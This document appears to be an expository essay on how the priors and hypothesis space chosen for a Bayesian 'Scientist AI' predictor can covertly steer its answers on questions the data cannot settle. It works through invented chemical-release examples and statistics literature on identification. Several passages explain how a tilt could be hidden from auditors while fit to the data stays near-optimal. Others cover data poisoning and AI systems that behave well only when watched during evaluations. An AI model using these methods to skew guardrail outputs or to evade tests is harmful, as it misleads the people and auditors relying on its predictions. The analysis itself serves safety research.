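# Covert steering of AI predictions through the choice of priors and hypotheses

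## How priors, hypotheses and data produce an AI's answer

Bayesian reasoning is a method for answering questions under uncertainty. It starts from a list of possible explanations, gives each one a starting weight, and shifts the weights as observations come in. Some AI researchers want to build question-answering systems on this method, partly because it makes a system's uncertainty explicit. The list and the starting weights don't come from the observations, so somebody has to choose them. Covert steering means choosing them to push the answers to particular questions in a wanted direction, while hiding this and keeping the system's fit to the evidence nearly as good as possible.

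Take a company that has developed a new industrial compound and asks an AI system how likely it is that releasing the compound at scale will cause severe harm. So far the company has released only small amounts, and every soil and water measurement has come back clean. Two explanations fit. On the dilution account, the compound breaks down at any scale and the chance of severe harm is 1%. On the accumulation account, it builds up in groundwater once releases pass a level that nobody has yet reached, and the chance is 60%. For small releases the two accounts give every measurement the same probability. (The figures here are invented.)

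Suppose two systems, A and B, learn from the same records. A starts with equal weights on the two accounts, and B starts at 99 to 1 in favour of dilution. The clean measurements don't change either system's weights, so A puts the risk at 30.5%, halfway between 1% and 60%, while B puts it at about 1.6%. Both systems fit the past equally well, but if the company holds back whenever the risk exceeds 5%, A stops the release and B allows it.

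### Weights, evidence and scores

Each of the two accounts is a hypothesis, and the hypothesis space is the set of explanations that a system is able to consider. A hypothesis's prior is its weight before the system takes the data into account. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the data that people actually observed. Its posterior is its weight afterwards, proportional to prior times likelihood. For two rival hypotheses Bayes' rule takes a convenient form in odds, where the prior odds are one prior divided by the other and the likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by the other:

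posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds didn't change on the release question because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Suppose the company also wants to know whether a high dose of the compound makes laboratory animals ill, which data can settle. Under a "toxic" hypothesis, 30% of dosed animals fall ill; under a "harmless" one, 5% do, which is the background rate. A starts at even odds, and B starts at 99 to 1 for "harmless". The company doses 40 animals and 12 fall ill. Each sick animal multiplies the odds on "toxic" by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each healthy one multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. With 12 sick animals and 28 healthy ones, the likelihood ratio is roughly 421,000. A's odds on "toxic" become about 421,000 to 1, and B's become about 4,250 to 1 because B started 99 times lower.

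To turn weights into an answer, a Bayesian system averages the answers that the hypotheses give, weighting each by its posterior:

P(answer | data) = sum over hypotheses of P(hypothesis | data) × P(answer | hypothesis, data)

Before the trial, A put the chance that the next dosed animal would fall ill at 17.5% and B put it at 5.25%. After the trial of forty animals, both put it at 30.0%. People usually defend subjective priors by pointing out that data can make such differences irrelevant, and this is a good defence wherever the data bear on the question.

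Forecasters often score such systems by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. Over the 40 animals, using natural logarithms, "toxic" has a total log loss of 24.4 and "harmless" has 37.4. The difference of about 12.95 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 421,000, so the two measures make the same comparison on different scales. If each system forecasts the animals one at a time and updates as it goes, B's lopsided prior makes its total log loss about 3.9 higher than A's. That penalty is modest and would hardly grow in a longer trial, but anyone who checks can see it.

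B incurs no penalty on the release question. Dilution and accumulation are observationally equivalent hypotheses, meaning that they give the same probability to all the available data but disagree about something else. The release question is a data-silent query because hypotheses that fit the available data equally well give different answers to it. No number of further records of small releases would help, because the odds between the two hypotheses would stay at their prior value.

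### The Scientist AI

The main proposal for an AI of this kind comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. So far it is a design and a research programme. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, gives 2027 as the date for the first demonstrations of working products.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the observations and weights them by their posterior probability. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Going through every possible theory would take far too much computing, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. One reason the paper gives for averaging is that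 two explanations can fit the observations equally well when only one of them predicts harm. A network trained by ordinary methods may settle on either, arbitrarily and with great confidence. Averaging includes both, so the answer still reflects the possible harm, to a degree that depends on the theories' weights.

Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that favors shorter theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down in some chosen language halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. They use that number to argue that a theory with a hidden agenda folded into it would start at a steep disadvantage. The same penalty also affects predictions about the compound. If the accumulation account takes ten bits more to write than the dilution account, the answer to the release question falls from 30.5% to just under 1.1%. That difference in length depends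 on the language, because the accumulation account is shorter if the vocabulary already has a term for build-up in groundwater. The 2025 paper leaves open which language to use and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories.

A second paper, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concentrates on a component that it names the Predictor. Given a statement y and a context x, the Predictor estimates

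Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a dataset of n records, and Pₙ is the posterior that results. For a taste of the input and output, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with 0.05 as the reply. A language model, by contrast, natively produces probabilities for the next piece of text. Those describe what people tend to write, and people write plenty of things that are false.

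Contextualization separates established facts from claims in the training data. It rewrites "X" as "this source said X", with the source, venue and date attached, and leaves the Predictor to infer whether X is true. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements go in as plain facts. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, the dataset records that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true, but the claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, an unobserved possibility whose probability the Predictor has to work out. The probability presumably ends up near zero because the claim conflicts with nearly everything else in the data. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for contextualization but does not yet supply an algorithm.

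For the compound, this means that a company report declaring the substance safe at any scale would enter the dataset as a record of what the company said. This protects against mistaking company claims for chemical facts, but it leaves more to inference. The AI has to weigh rival hypotheses about whether the report reflects knowledge or commercial interest, and where no measurement bears on that question, the hypotheses' prior weights decide the answer.

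LawZero first plans to use the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The 2026 design applies the same idea to the Predictor's own answers. The surrounding software withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing that figure, so the user gets no prediction. A biased answer would do the most damage in a guardrail, because many of the questions concern actions that nobody has tried, and whether each action goes ahead depends on a single number.

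Both papers treat the Predictor's lack of freedom as a safety feature. In the 2025 version, every query has "a unique correct probability (according to the world model)", apart from queries that assume something impossible, for which any number would do. Bengio and colleagues want uniqueness because a system with several equally correct answers could pick among them to influence the world. But the answer is unique only relative to a given world model. A and B each have a unique correct answer to the release question, 30.5% for A and 1.6% for B, and neither can choose a different one. More computing power brings a system closer to the answer that its own prior and data imply, which for B means a more exact 1.6%.

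The definition of honesty in the 2026 paper works the same way. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, in the sense that its outputs are "fixed by the prior, model class, and data" and do not respond to any preference about what the answers will bring about. (The model class is the same thing as the hypothesis space.) They acknowledge that an honest Predictor can be wrong, and they list a bad prior among the causes. Honesty in this sense covers how the Predictor gets from its inputs to its answers, but not how anyone arrived at those inputs. LawZero's overall safety argument combines a theorem with several further premises, one of which is that the prior and dataset are neutral.

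### What counts as covert steering

Covert steering meets four conditions. First, somebody chose the prior, or left out a hypothesis, to get a particular answer. Second, the choice targets particular queries and leaves the system's other answers roughly unchanged. Third, the system's log loss on the observed data stays at or near the best achievable. Fourth, whoever made the choice hides it or the reason for it. A tilted prior is one whose weights somebody chose in order to change the answer to a particular query.

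Targeted steering and good fit to the data tend to go together. If a developer made a system lean towards "harmless" on every chemical question, its log loss would rise wherever trials exist, as B's did with the 40 animals. A lean confined to questions the data don't address would not raise log loss. Secrecy is separate from both targeting and fit. A health agency might publish a rule that its models must give accumulation at least even odds, in order to get cautious answers. The rule would steer those answers, but anyone could read it and argue with it.

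An honest error can produce the same numbers. If B's 99 to 1 came from a chemist who had sincerely concluded that compounds of this sort rarely accumulate, B would give the same 1.6% as a system whose maker wanted the release to go through. The two systems would differ only in why those odds were chosen, and nobody could tell that from the answer to this one question.

Misuse by a user is easier to distinguish from covert steering, because the harm comes from what people do with accurate answers. The person asking about the toxin may get a sound probability and do something terrible with it. The 2025 paper also raises the possibility of a user who keeps asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the replies. Covert steering corrupts the answers themselves, and its victims may be using the system as intended.

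In discussions of AI safety, covert steering through the prior is most likely to be confused with goals that form inside a model during training. The Scientist AI was designed chiefly with that second danger in mind. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces agency to a system's means of acting, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while pursuing the third. A Predictor with a hidden goal would have to depart from the posterior, which the paper writes as Pₙ, on the questions that matter to that goal, and training penalizes such departures. A tilted prior changes Pₙ itself, so training pushes the network towards the tilt. The trained network can then match its target perfectly, without having any goal, and still give the answer that somebody wanted.

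The developer is one of two kinds of actor who could covertly steer an AI's predictions. Developers can set the prior through the weights themselves, the language that determines which theories count as short, the procedure that proposes hypotheses, and the rules for which records enter the dataset as plain facts. A developer can adjust any of these before training begins, and only has to hide the reason from users, auditors and perhaps colleagues.

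The other is an outsider who can influence the prior only through data. In strict Bayesian terms, data change the posterior and not the prior, but in practice the weights a system has learned from one body of text serve as its prior for the next question. Bengio and colleagues also plan, in the short term, to build a guardrail by adapting an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses, which would give anyone who influenced that model's training text some influence over the hypotheses it proposes. Deliberately adding, removing or altering training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. Contextualization makes the crudest form of poisoning less effective, because a planted falsehood enters the dataset only as something that a source said. The outsider also has less control than the developer and has to hide the tampering from the developer as well.

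## Prior ratios that data cannot change

Systems A and B kept their different answers to the release question because the clean measurements multiplied their odds by exactly 1. Any pair of hypotheses that give the data equal probability will behave this way, and the proof is short. For each hypothesis H, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

where D stands for all the data and P(D) is their probability averaged over every hypothesis. Dividing the equation for H1 by the equation for H2 removes P(D) and leaves the odds form of the rule. If both hypotheses give D the same probability, the likelihood ratio equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The size of D doesn't matter. Ten records leave the odds where they started, and so do ten billion.

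The data can change the probabilities of H1 and H2 but not the ratio between them. Suppose H1 starts at 0.5%, H2 at 49.5% and a third hypothesis at 50%, and measurements then refute the third. H1 rises to 1% and H2 to 99%. Someone who tracked only H1 would see its probability double, although it is still 99 times less likely than H2.

Now take a harsher version of the accumulation account as H1, one that gives severe harm from a full-scale release a probability of 0.9. H2 is the dilution account, which gives it 0.01, and both fit the records of small releases equally well. If w is the weight on H1, the answer to the release question is

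0.9w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.01 + 0.89w

Weighting the two hypotheses 50:50 gives a prediction of 0.455. Weighting them 1:99 gives 0.019, which is 24 times lower. The log loss on past data is identical, because if each hypothesis gives the data a probability of p, the mixture gives wp + (1 − w)p, which is p for every w, where w is the weight on the hypothesis that predicts 0.9. A designer can therefore choose any prediction between 0.01 and 0.9 and set w to produce it. A prediction below 0.05, for example, requires w below about 0.045.

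This limits what convergence theorems can guarantee. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the posterior settles on the true theory as independent observations from a fixed source accumulate. The proof assumes that the true theory has some prior weight and that all the theories are distinct as distributions over observations, which rules out pairs like H1 and H2. For data that aren't independent draws, the paper drops the distinctness condition and proves a weaker guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. If H1 is true and starts at 1%, setting δ to 0.1 gives 90% confidence that its weight will never fall below 0.1%, but the guarantee doesn't imply that its weight will rise.

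### Parameters that the data do not reach

Statisticians and econometricians call this problem a failure of identification. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) calls a quantity identified if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses. Records of small releases don't identify the probability of severe harm from a full-scale release, because that probability has different values under H1 and H2.

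Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, splits the unknowns into a parameter φ, which fixes the distribution of the data, and a second parameter λ, which has no further effect on it. Bayes' rule for λ, with φ held at some value, is

p(λ | φ, D) ∝ p(D | φ, λ) × p(λ | φ) = p(D | φ) × p(λ | φ)

The factor p(D | φ) is the same for every λ, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is

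p(λ | φ, D) = p(λ | φ)

The data do not change the distribution of λ given φ. In the release example, φ covers everything about how the compound behaves in small amounts, and λ has two values, "accumulates" and "dilutes".

Bayesians have argued for decades about how much this matters. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, trace the dispute back to Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". A proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) does always yield a proper posterior, and the calculation runs normally. Joseph Kadane replied, in effect, that identification is a property of the likelihood, so Bayesians face the same gap in the data as anyone else. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts both points. The analysis is always possible, but there is no "Bayesian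 free lunch", because for some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. San Martín and González reach a similar view more abstractly, concluding that all learning is about the smallest parameter that is enough to describe how the data arise, which is φ here. The ease that Lindley found reassuring contributes to the problem of covert steering, because a system that has learned nothing about λ still returns a well-formed probability for it.

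Gustafson uses a survey of HIV prevalence to illustrate a prior that data cannot change. Researchers drew blood from 787 people and got 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. Let s be the share of people with missing results who are in fact positive. If s is 0, prevalence in the sample is 52/787, or 6.6%. If s is 1, it is 88/787, or 11.2%. More sampling with the same pattern of missing results would not narrow that range, because the missing results carry no information about s. Gustafson gives s a uniform prior, and its posterior is uniform whatever the data. The resulting average estimate of prevalence is about 9.1%. Assuming instead that results go missing regardless of infection gives an estimate of about 7.0% from the same data.

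Econometricians call the range from 6.6% to 11.2% an identified set. Liao and Simoni (2013) explain in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* that prior information about the unidentified quantity determines which areas inside such a set are more likely, but does not affect the set's boundary. This influence remains however large the sample, so *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a paper on robust Bayesian methods, treats a badly chosen prior as a greater concern under partial identification than elsewhere.

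A prior can also make the answer look more precise than the data allow. If a very large survey found the same proportions and its analysts used a prior confining s to values below 0.2, they would report a prevalence between 6.6% and 7.5%. A reader could easily attribute the narrow interval to the sample size. Less extreme priors also have some of this effect. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples the standard Bayesian interval leaves out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas conventional confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

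Florens and Simoni describe an extreme case in which the data depend only on the sum of two unknowns and the prior forces the unknowns to be equal. This is like weighing two parcels together, getting 10 kilograms, and concluding that each weighs 5. With this prior, the model counts as identified in the Bayesian sense, but they call such identification "completely artificial" because it comes from giving every unequal pair a prior probability of zero.

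Even a flat prior requires a choice. Over an unbounded range, a flat prior isn't a probability distribution, and the posterior may not be one either. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) restates that a valid posterior requires a proper distribution for the unidentified parameter given the identified one. Someone still has to supply that distribution. Over a bounded range, whether a prior is flat depends on the choice of scale. For example, a prior that is uniform over the share of missing people who are positive isn't uniform over their odds of being positive.

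Gustafson measures the effect of a badly chosen prior by imagining a long run of studies. "Nature's prior" generates the true values, and an investigator analyses each study with a prior of their own. Average squared error is lowest when the two priors match. The extra error from a mismatch disappears as the samples grow if the quantity is identified, but remains in the limit if it is unidentified. In one example, the outcome comes from an imperfect test, and the investigator puts half the prior weight on the test being perfect. If the test is never perfect, the typical error (the square root of average squared error) is 45% higher than it would be without that assumption. If the test is perfect in half of the studies, the typical error is 25% lower. So one prior on an unidentified quantity can be better than another, but an investigator needs knowledge from outside the dataset to tell which.

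### What the data can rule out

The rule about λ holds φ fixed, but learning φ can rule out some values of λ. In the imperfect test example, let λ be the test's sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases it detects. Suppose the test is better than guessing and comes back positive for 92% of some group. The positive rate in any group lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, so the sensitivity must be at least 92%, even though no one has measured it directly. The remaining values keep the relative weights they had in the prior, given φ.

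The exception also has a looser form. If the prior links λ to φ, learning φ shifts the overall weights on λ, even when it rules nothing out. Florens and Simoni consider this one of the attractions of Bayesian methods, because the data can then inform us about a quantity they don't directly reach. But the prior also sets the strength and direction of the link.

A developer could hide a tilt in that link. Suppose small releases will measure φ, which is whether the compound breaks down quickly or slowly in shallow soil. An untilted prior and a tilted one both give each speed a 50% chance. The untilted prior gives accumulation a 50% chance at either speed, while the tilted prior gives it a 1% chance if breakdown is quick and a 99% chance if it is slow. Before any measurements, both priors give accumulation an overall chance of 50%, and both systems answer the release question with 0.455. The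 small releases then show quick breakdown. The untilted system stays at 0.455, while the tilted one drops to 0.019, which looks like a reassuring finding from the evidence. The two systems have the same log loss, since both gave quick breakdown a probability of 50%.

A developer who had already seen pilot results would know which half of the link would matter. An auditor who checked only the overall weight on accumulation would find an even split. A link like this isn't suspicious in itself, because a chemist may have good reasons to think that breakdown in shallow soil is relevant to build-up in groundwater. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set together with information about the conditional prior. In the compound example, that would mean publishing the 1% and 99% alongside the final 0.019.

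### Hypotheses that are nearly equivalent

Most rival explanations differ at least slightly in their predictions, and the size of the difference determines how many observations it takes to undo a tilt in the prior. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log odds. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that when the observations are independent and H1 is true, the average addition equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hypotheses, which is H1's average advantage in log loss. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

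Suppose H1 predicts better by 0.001 nats per observation. That is about the gap between giving a yes-or-no measurement a 50% chance and giving it 52.2%, when 50% is correct. Prior odds of 99:1 against H1 equal ln 99, or 4.6 nats, so it takes about 4,600 observations on average to cancel them. For hypotheses this close, the variance of each observation's contribution is roughly twice its average, so after 4,600 observations there is only about an even chance that the odds favor H1. Raising that chance to 98% takes about 16,000 observations.

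| H1's advantage per observation | Observations to cancel 99:1 | Observations to cancel 1,000,000:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 46 | 138 |
| 0.001 nats | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 0.000001 nats | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |
| 0 | never | never |

Making the prior ratio about ten thousand times larger only triples the data needed to cancel it, whereas making the better hypothesis's predictive advantage per observation a thousand times smaller multiplies the data needed by a thousand. Someone who wants a lasting bias therefore does better to choose a question on which the hypotheses make nearly the same predictions than to increase the prior ratio. Only observations that help distinguish the hypotheses count toward these totals. A system might train on a billion records, of which only 200 concern how this compound behaves in groundwater.

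Some pairs of models are an intermediate case, in which data shift the odds by a fixed factor and no further. In the HIV survey, Gustafson compared the assumption that results go missing at random with the model that leaves s free. The data favoured the random model by a factor of 3.73, even though its assumption is known to be untestable. This happened because the two priors differed on how many results would be missing, which has no bearing on whether the missing people were infected. The free model's prior implied that about half of all results would be missing and gave little weight to shares as low as the observed 4.6%, while the random model's prior treated all shares as equally likely. With unlimited data in the same proportions, the factor would level off near 3.8.

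A designer could therefore also steer predictions by including the harmful hypothesis in a form that predicts some irrelevant detail badly, so that the data would appear to count against harm. The defence is to add a version with the detail corrected, but somebody has to notice that the detail is the problem.

A tilt can also go wrong for its designer, if the data turn out to favour the hypothesis that the prior had pushed down. Even then, the penalty in log loss is small. A system that mixes hypotheses with prior weights wᵢ gives the data a probability of

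M(D) = w₁P₁(D) + w₂P₂(D) + …

Every term is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If the hypothesis that fits best has weight w and gives the data a probability of P_best(D), then M(D) ≥ w × P_best(D). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−ln M(D) ≤ −ln P_best(D) + ln(1/w)

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, so the mixture loses at most ln(1/w) more than its best hypothesis, no matter how much data it sees. This is a standard result, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same proof in an appendix. When w = 0.01, the limit is 4.6 nats. System B's extra loss almost reached this limit in the animal trial. Its total loss was 3.9 nats higher than System A's, rather than 4.6, because A's even prior split had added 0.7 nats to A's own loss.

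An extra loss of 4.6 nats, spread over a million observations, is 0.0000046 nats per observation. A neural network that only approximates its target could easily have larger errors than that, and anyone comparing average scores would miss the tilt. Tilting many questions can increase the loss. If a developer tilts a thousand independent questions at 99:1 and the data settle every one of them the other way, the extra loss is at most 4,600 nats, or 0.0046 per observation, which starts to be measurable. Tilts on questions that the data never settle add no loss.

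The bound shows that a Bayesian mixture predicts well even when nobody knows in advance which hypothesis is right. It also means that good prediction can't single out a prior. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that no scheme can do uniformly better than a mixture that gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, and notes that this leaves open how to choose the weights. Its argument for a prior that favours short programs, like the one proposed for the Scientist AI, is that this prior gives the smallest loss bounds among a broad class of weightings, up to an additive constant. But an additive constant in log loss corresponds to a multiplicative constant in prior weight, so the theorem allows a tilt of 99:1, which is an additive constant of 4.6 nats.

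### Whether new experiments would separate them

A working scientist might object that real hypotheses seldom stay equivalent for long, because if H1 and H2 disagree about anything observable, some experiment can tell them apart. This is true of many questions, including many that data at first seem unable to settle. For example, if an accumulation hypothesis specifies a mechanism, such as binding to a certain sediment, a laboratory could soon test its predictions without releasing anything.

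Philosophers of science call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Some rival theories predict the same result for every possible observation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a harmless example in the 2026 design for the Predictor, where a model in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds can't be distinguished from one in which pounds determine kilograms. Other rivals agree only on the evidence so far, and these are easy to construct. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". A preference for simplicity sensibly favors "green" over "grue", but it also counts against ordinary threshold effects, where a pattern holds up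 to some point and then changes. Covert steering only requires that the rival theories fit the evidence equally well until somebody makes the decision.

Partial tests help by ruling out some hypotheses. Suppose a system assigns a prior weight of 5% to each of ten release levels at which accumulation might begin, and the remaining 50% to dilution. The company runs contained trials up to the fifth level, which would reveal any accumulation, and finds none. This eliminates five hypotheses and lowers the total weight on accumulation from 50% to 33%, but each remaining threshold is still one-tenth as likely as dilution. After the same trials, a system that began with 0.1% on each threshold and 99% on dilution would put accumulation at 0.5%. Both systems now assign less probability to accumulation, but their priors still determine how much they assign to levels six to ten.

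For some questions, the decisive test is the event that people want to avoid. One full-scale release followed by severe harm would multiply the odds on H1 by 90 and move a system that started at 1:99 to about 48%, but this strong evidence would come too late to prevent the harm. The same problem arises with releasing a self-spreading organism or altering the planet's climate, because a full-scale trial would be the very action under consideration. Some harms can be tested for but develop too slowly, such as a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure when a regulator has to rule this year.

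Other questions concern things that nobody observes directly. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer their probability. Examples include whether a rival state plans to attack and whether an advanced AI system would evade human control if it had a real opportunity. Testers can stage a fake opportunity, but a system that recognises the test may behave well for that reason. The hypothesis that the system is trustworthy and the hypothesis that it behaves well only when watched then predict the same test results. Tests that the system fails to recognise would distinguish the two, but Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems are getting better at detecting evaluations and adjusting their behaviour, which makes such tests harder to design.

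The 2024 paper describes a case in which new evidence can favour the wrong theory. Under one theory, a variable equals 1 when harm has occurred, and under another, it equals 1 when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so their prior odds don't change. If the recording fails, the observations favour the theory about recorded harm, because they all come from the faulty record. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the theory about actual harm shouldn't be expected to prevail naturally, even if no recording mistakes ever occur.

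Even when a decisive and harmless experiment exists, the prior can influence whether anyone chooses to run it. Experiments are commonly ranked by expected information gain, the average amount by which the result should change the weights. Suppose a sealed trial would end in contamination with probability 0.9 under H1 and 0.01 under H2. With even weights, the expected gain is about 0.50 nats. With weights of 1:99, it is about 0.035 nats, roughly one-fourteenth as much. A system that ranks experiments this way would therefore give this one a lower rank because of the same skewed prior that the experiment could expose.

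Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied this double role of the prior in adaptive design optimization, which psychologists use to choose each participant's next question by expected information gain. They simulated experiments in which the prior didn't match the population. The adaptive method still outperformed other designs at estimating a parameter within a known model. But when the aim was to choose between models, a mismatched prior could lead the analysis to favour the wrong one, and adaptive selection made the problem worse. The simulations represent honest mistakes about populations of experimental participants, so they don't show how large the effect would be for chemical or AI risks. The method would rank questions in the same way if somebody had biased the prior on purpose.

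## Omitted rivals, zero priors and catch-all hypotheses

A developer who wants a low answer to the release question could leave the accumulation account out of the system, which goes further than tilting the prior. This has the same effect as giving the account a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

Lindley warned against giving a prior of zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods, a principle he called Cromwell's rule. A prior of one breaks the rule because it gives every rival a prior of zero. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Suppose evidence favours a hypothesis by a billion to one. If its prior was one in a million, its odds rise to 1,000:1. If somebody left the hypothesis out, its probability stays at zero, and the probability it should have gained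 goes to whichever listed hypothesis fits the evidence least badly.

Leaving out a hypothesis can make another look certain. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of that result is 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless and one in ten billion if it is careful, so if she started at even odds, she is now 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she had included that hypothesis with the same prior as the others, it would now be 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

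The inspector had a warning because both of her hypotheses made the results very surprising, which is what tests for missing hypotheses detect. There is no such warning in the release question, because dilution predicts clean measurements from small releases as well as accumulation does. A system without the accumulation account would therefore never find the records surprising.

### Merging of opinions

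In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that Bayesians often cite when critics call priors arbitrary. Two forecasters, P and Q, watch the same endless sequence of observations. If P rules out nothing that Q allows, then Q gives probability one to their forecasts merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If Q also rules out nothing that P allows, both forecasters expect this, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

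The animal trial shows why the theorem's condition is necessary. Suppose a third system, C, has only the "harmless" hypothesis. After 12 of the 40 animals have fallen ill, A and B both put the next animal's risk at 30%. C still puts it at 5%, and would do so even after 4,000 animals, because unlike A and B it gives zero probability to a long-run illness rate of 30%. C's total log loss over the 40 animals is 37.4 nats, against about 25.1 for A. If the compound is toxic, this gap grows by about 0.32 nats per additional animal, whereas B's penalty for starting at 99:1 never exceeds 4.6 nats. Omitting a hypothesis is therefore a conspicuous way to bias predictions on a question that data can settle.

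The condition that one party's prior rules out nothing the other's allows is hard to meet when the priors cover endless sequences. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* proves that if somebody draws two priors at random, under a very permissive definition of "random", the probability that they have any chance of merging is zero, even if merging means only agreeing about the next observation. Almost surely, one prior gives probability one to a set of sequences to which the other gives probability zero. Developers don't pick priors at random, and two systems built on the same chemistry would share many assumptions, so the result doesn't predict how often real systems will disagree. But it does mean that anyone who relies on merging has to argue that the condition holds in their case.

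Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only forecasts of what the parties will observe. From the first day, A and B have made identical forecasts for small releases. As long as the sequence contains only small releases, their opinions have already merged in the theorem's sense, yet A still answers the release question with 30.5% and B with 1.6%.

### Where a positive prior makes no difference

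Cromwell's rule gives little protection when the data don't bear on the query. The table uses the more pessimistic version of the accumulation account, under which the chance of severe harm is 0.9, compared with 0.01 under the dilution account.

| Prior weight on accumulation | Answer from small releases alone | Answer after evidence of a billion to one for accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.900 |
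| 1% | 0.019 | 0.900 |
| One in a million | 0.010001 | 0.899 |
| Zero | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Before strong evidence arrives, a prior of zero and a prior of one in a million give answers that differ by less than a millionth, which is too little to change any realistic decision. Once strong evidence arrives, the answer depends almost entirely on whether the prior was zero.

A developer could therefore obey Cromwell's rule and still get the release approved. This might even be safer for the developer than leaving the hypothesis out, because the developer could truthfully tell an auditor that the system considers accumulation. A stricter rule could set a minimum weight, such as 1%, but at most a hundred mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have that much, so somebody would have to decide which ones qualify.

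### Three ways to leave a hypothesis out

LawZero's 2026 design builds Cromwell's rule into its hypothesis space. Its hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others and on random noise. Bengio and colleagues require every causal model in the class to have a positive prior and at least one of them to be correct. They support the second requirement by pointing out that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. Together the two requirements guarantee that a correct model has a prior above zero, but they don't specify how far above.

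The most literal omission is a hypothesis that lies outside the formal class. If a developer allows only straight-line relations between dose and harm, the class cannot include a threshold effect, whatever the data. LawZero's class is far broader but still limited. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, which excludes laws of nature that change on a given date. The class should still allow a threshold effect, provided that the engineers treat small and large releases as one mechanism with the amount released as an input. If they treated them as separate mechanisms, the large release would have to share a mechanism with some past event, and accumulation might not be among the mechanisms available.

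*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a universal class of hypotheses formally solves the problem of omitted hypotheses, because it already contains any reasonable one. The class comes with a prior that favours short descriptions, as the Scientist AI's prior does. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) reply that no Bayesian can include every possible truth, even in theory, and trace the point to Hilary Putnam's work of 1963.

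Putnam's argument shows that any predictor a computer can run must give zero prior weight to some definite hypothesis. For any such predictor, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the next digit is always the one the predictor gives the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence too, so it is a definite hypothesis. But the predictor loses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every digit, so its total loss grows without limit. If the hypothesis had a prior weight w above zero, the total loss could never exceed ln(1/w), so its weight must have been zero. The universal mixture is exempt only because no computer can run it. Sequences like this are contrived and have little to do with groundwater.

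A hypothesis can also be in the class but have such a long description that its prior is practically zero. A hundred extra bits of description cut its prior weight by a factor of about 10^30. If the "toxic" hypothesis had started with this handicap, data from about 214 animals would have cancelled it on average, but on the release question the handicap would be permanent.

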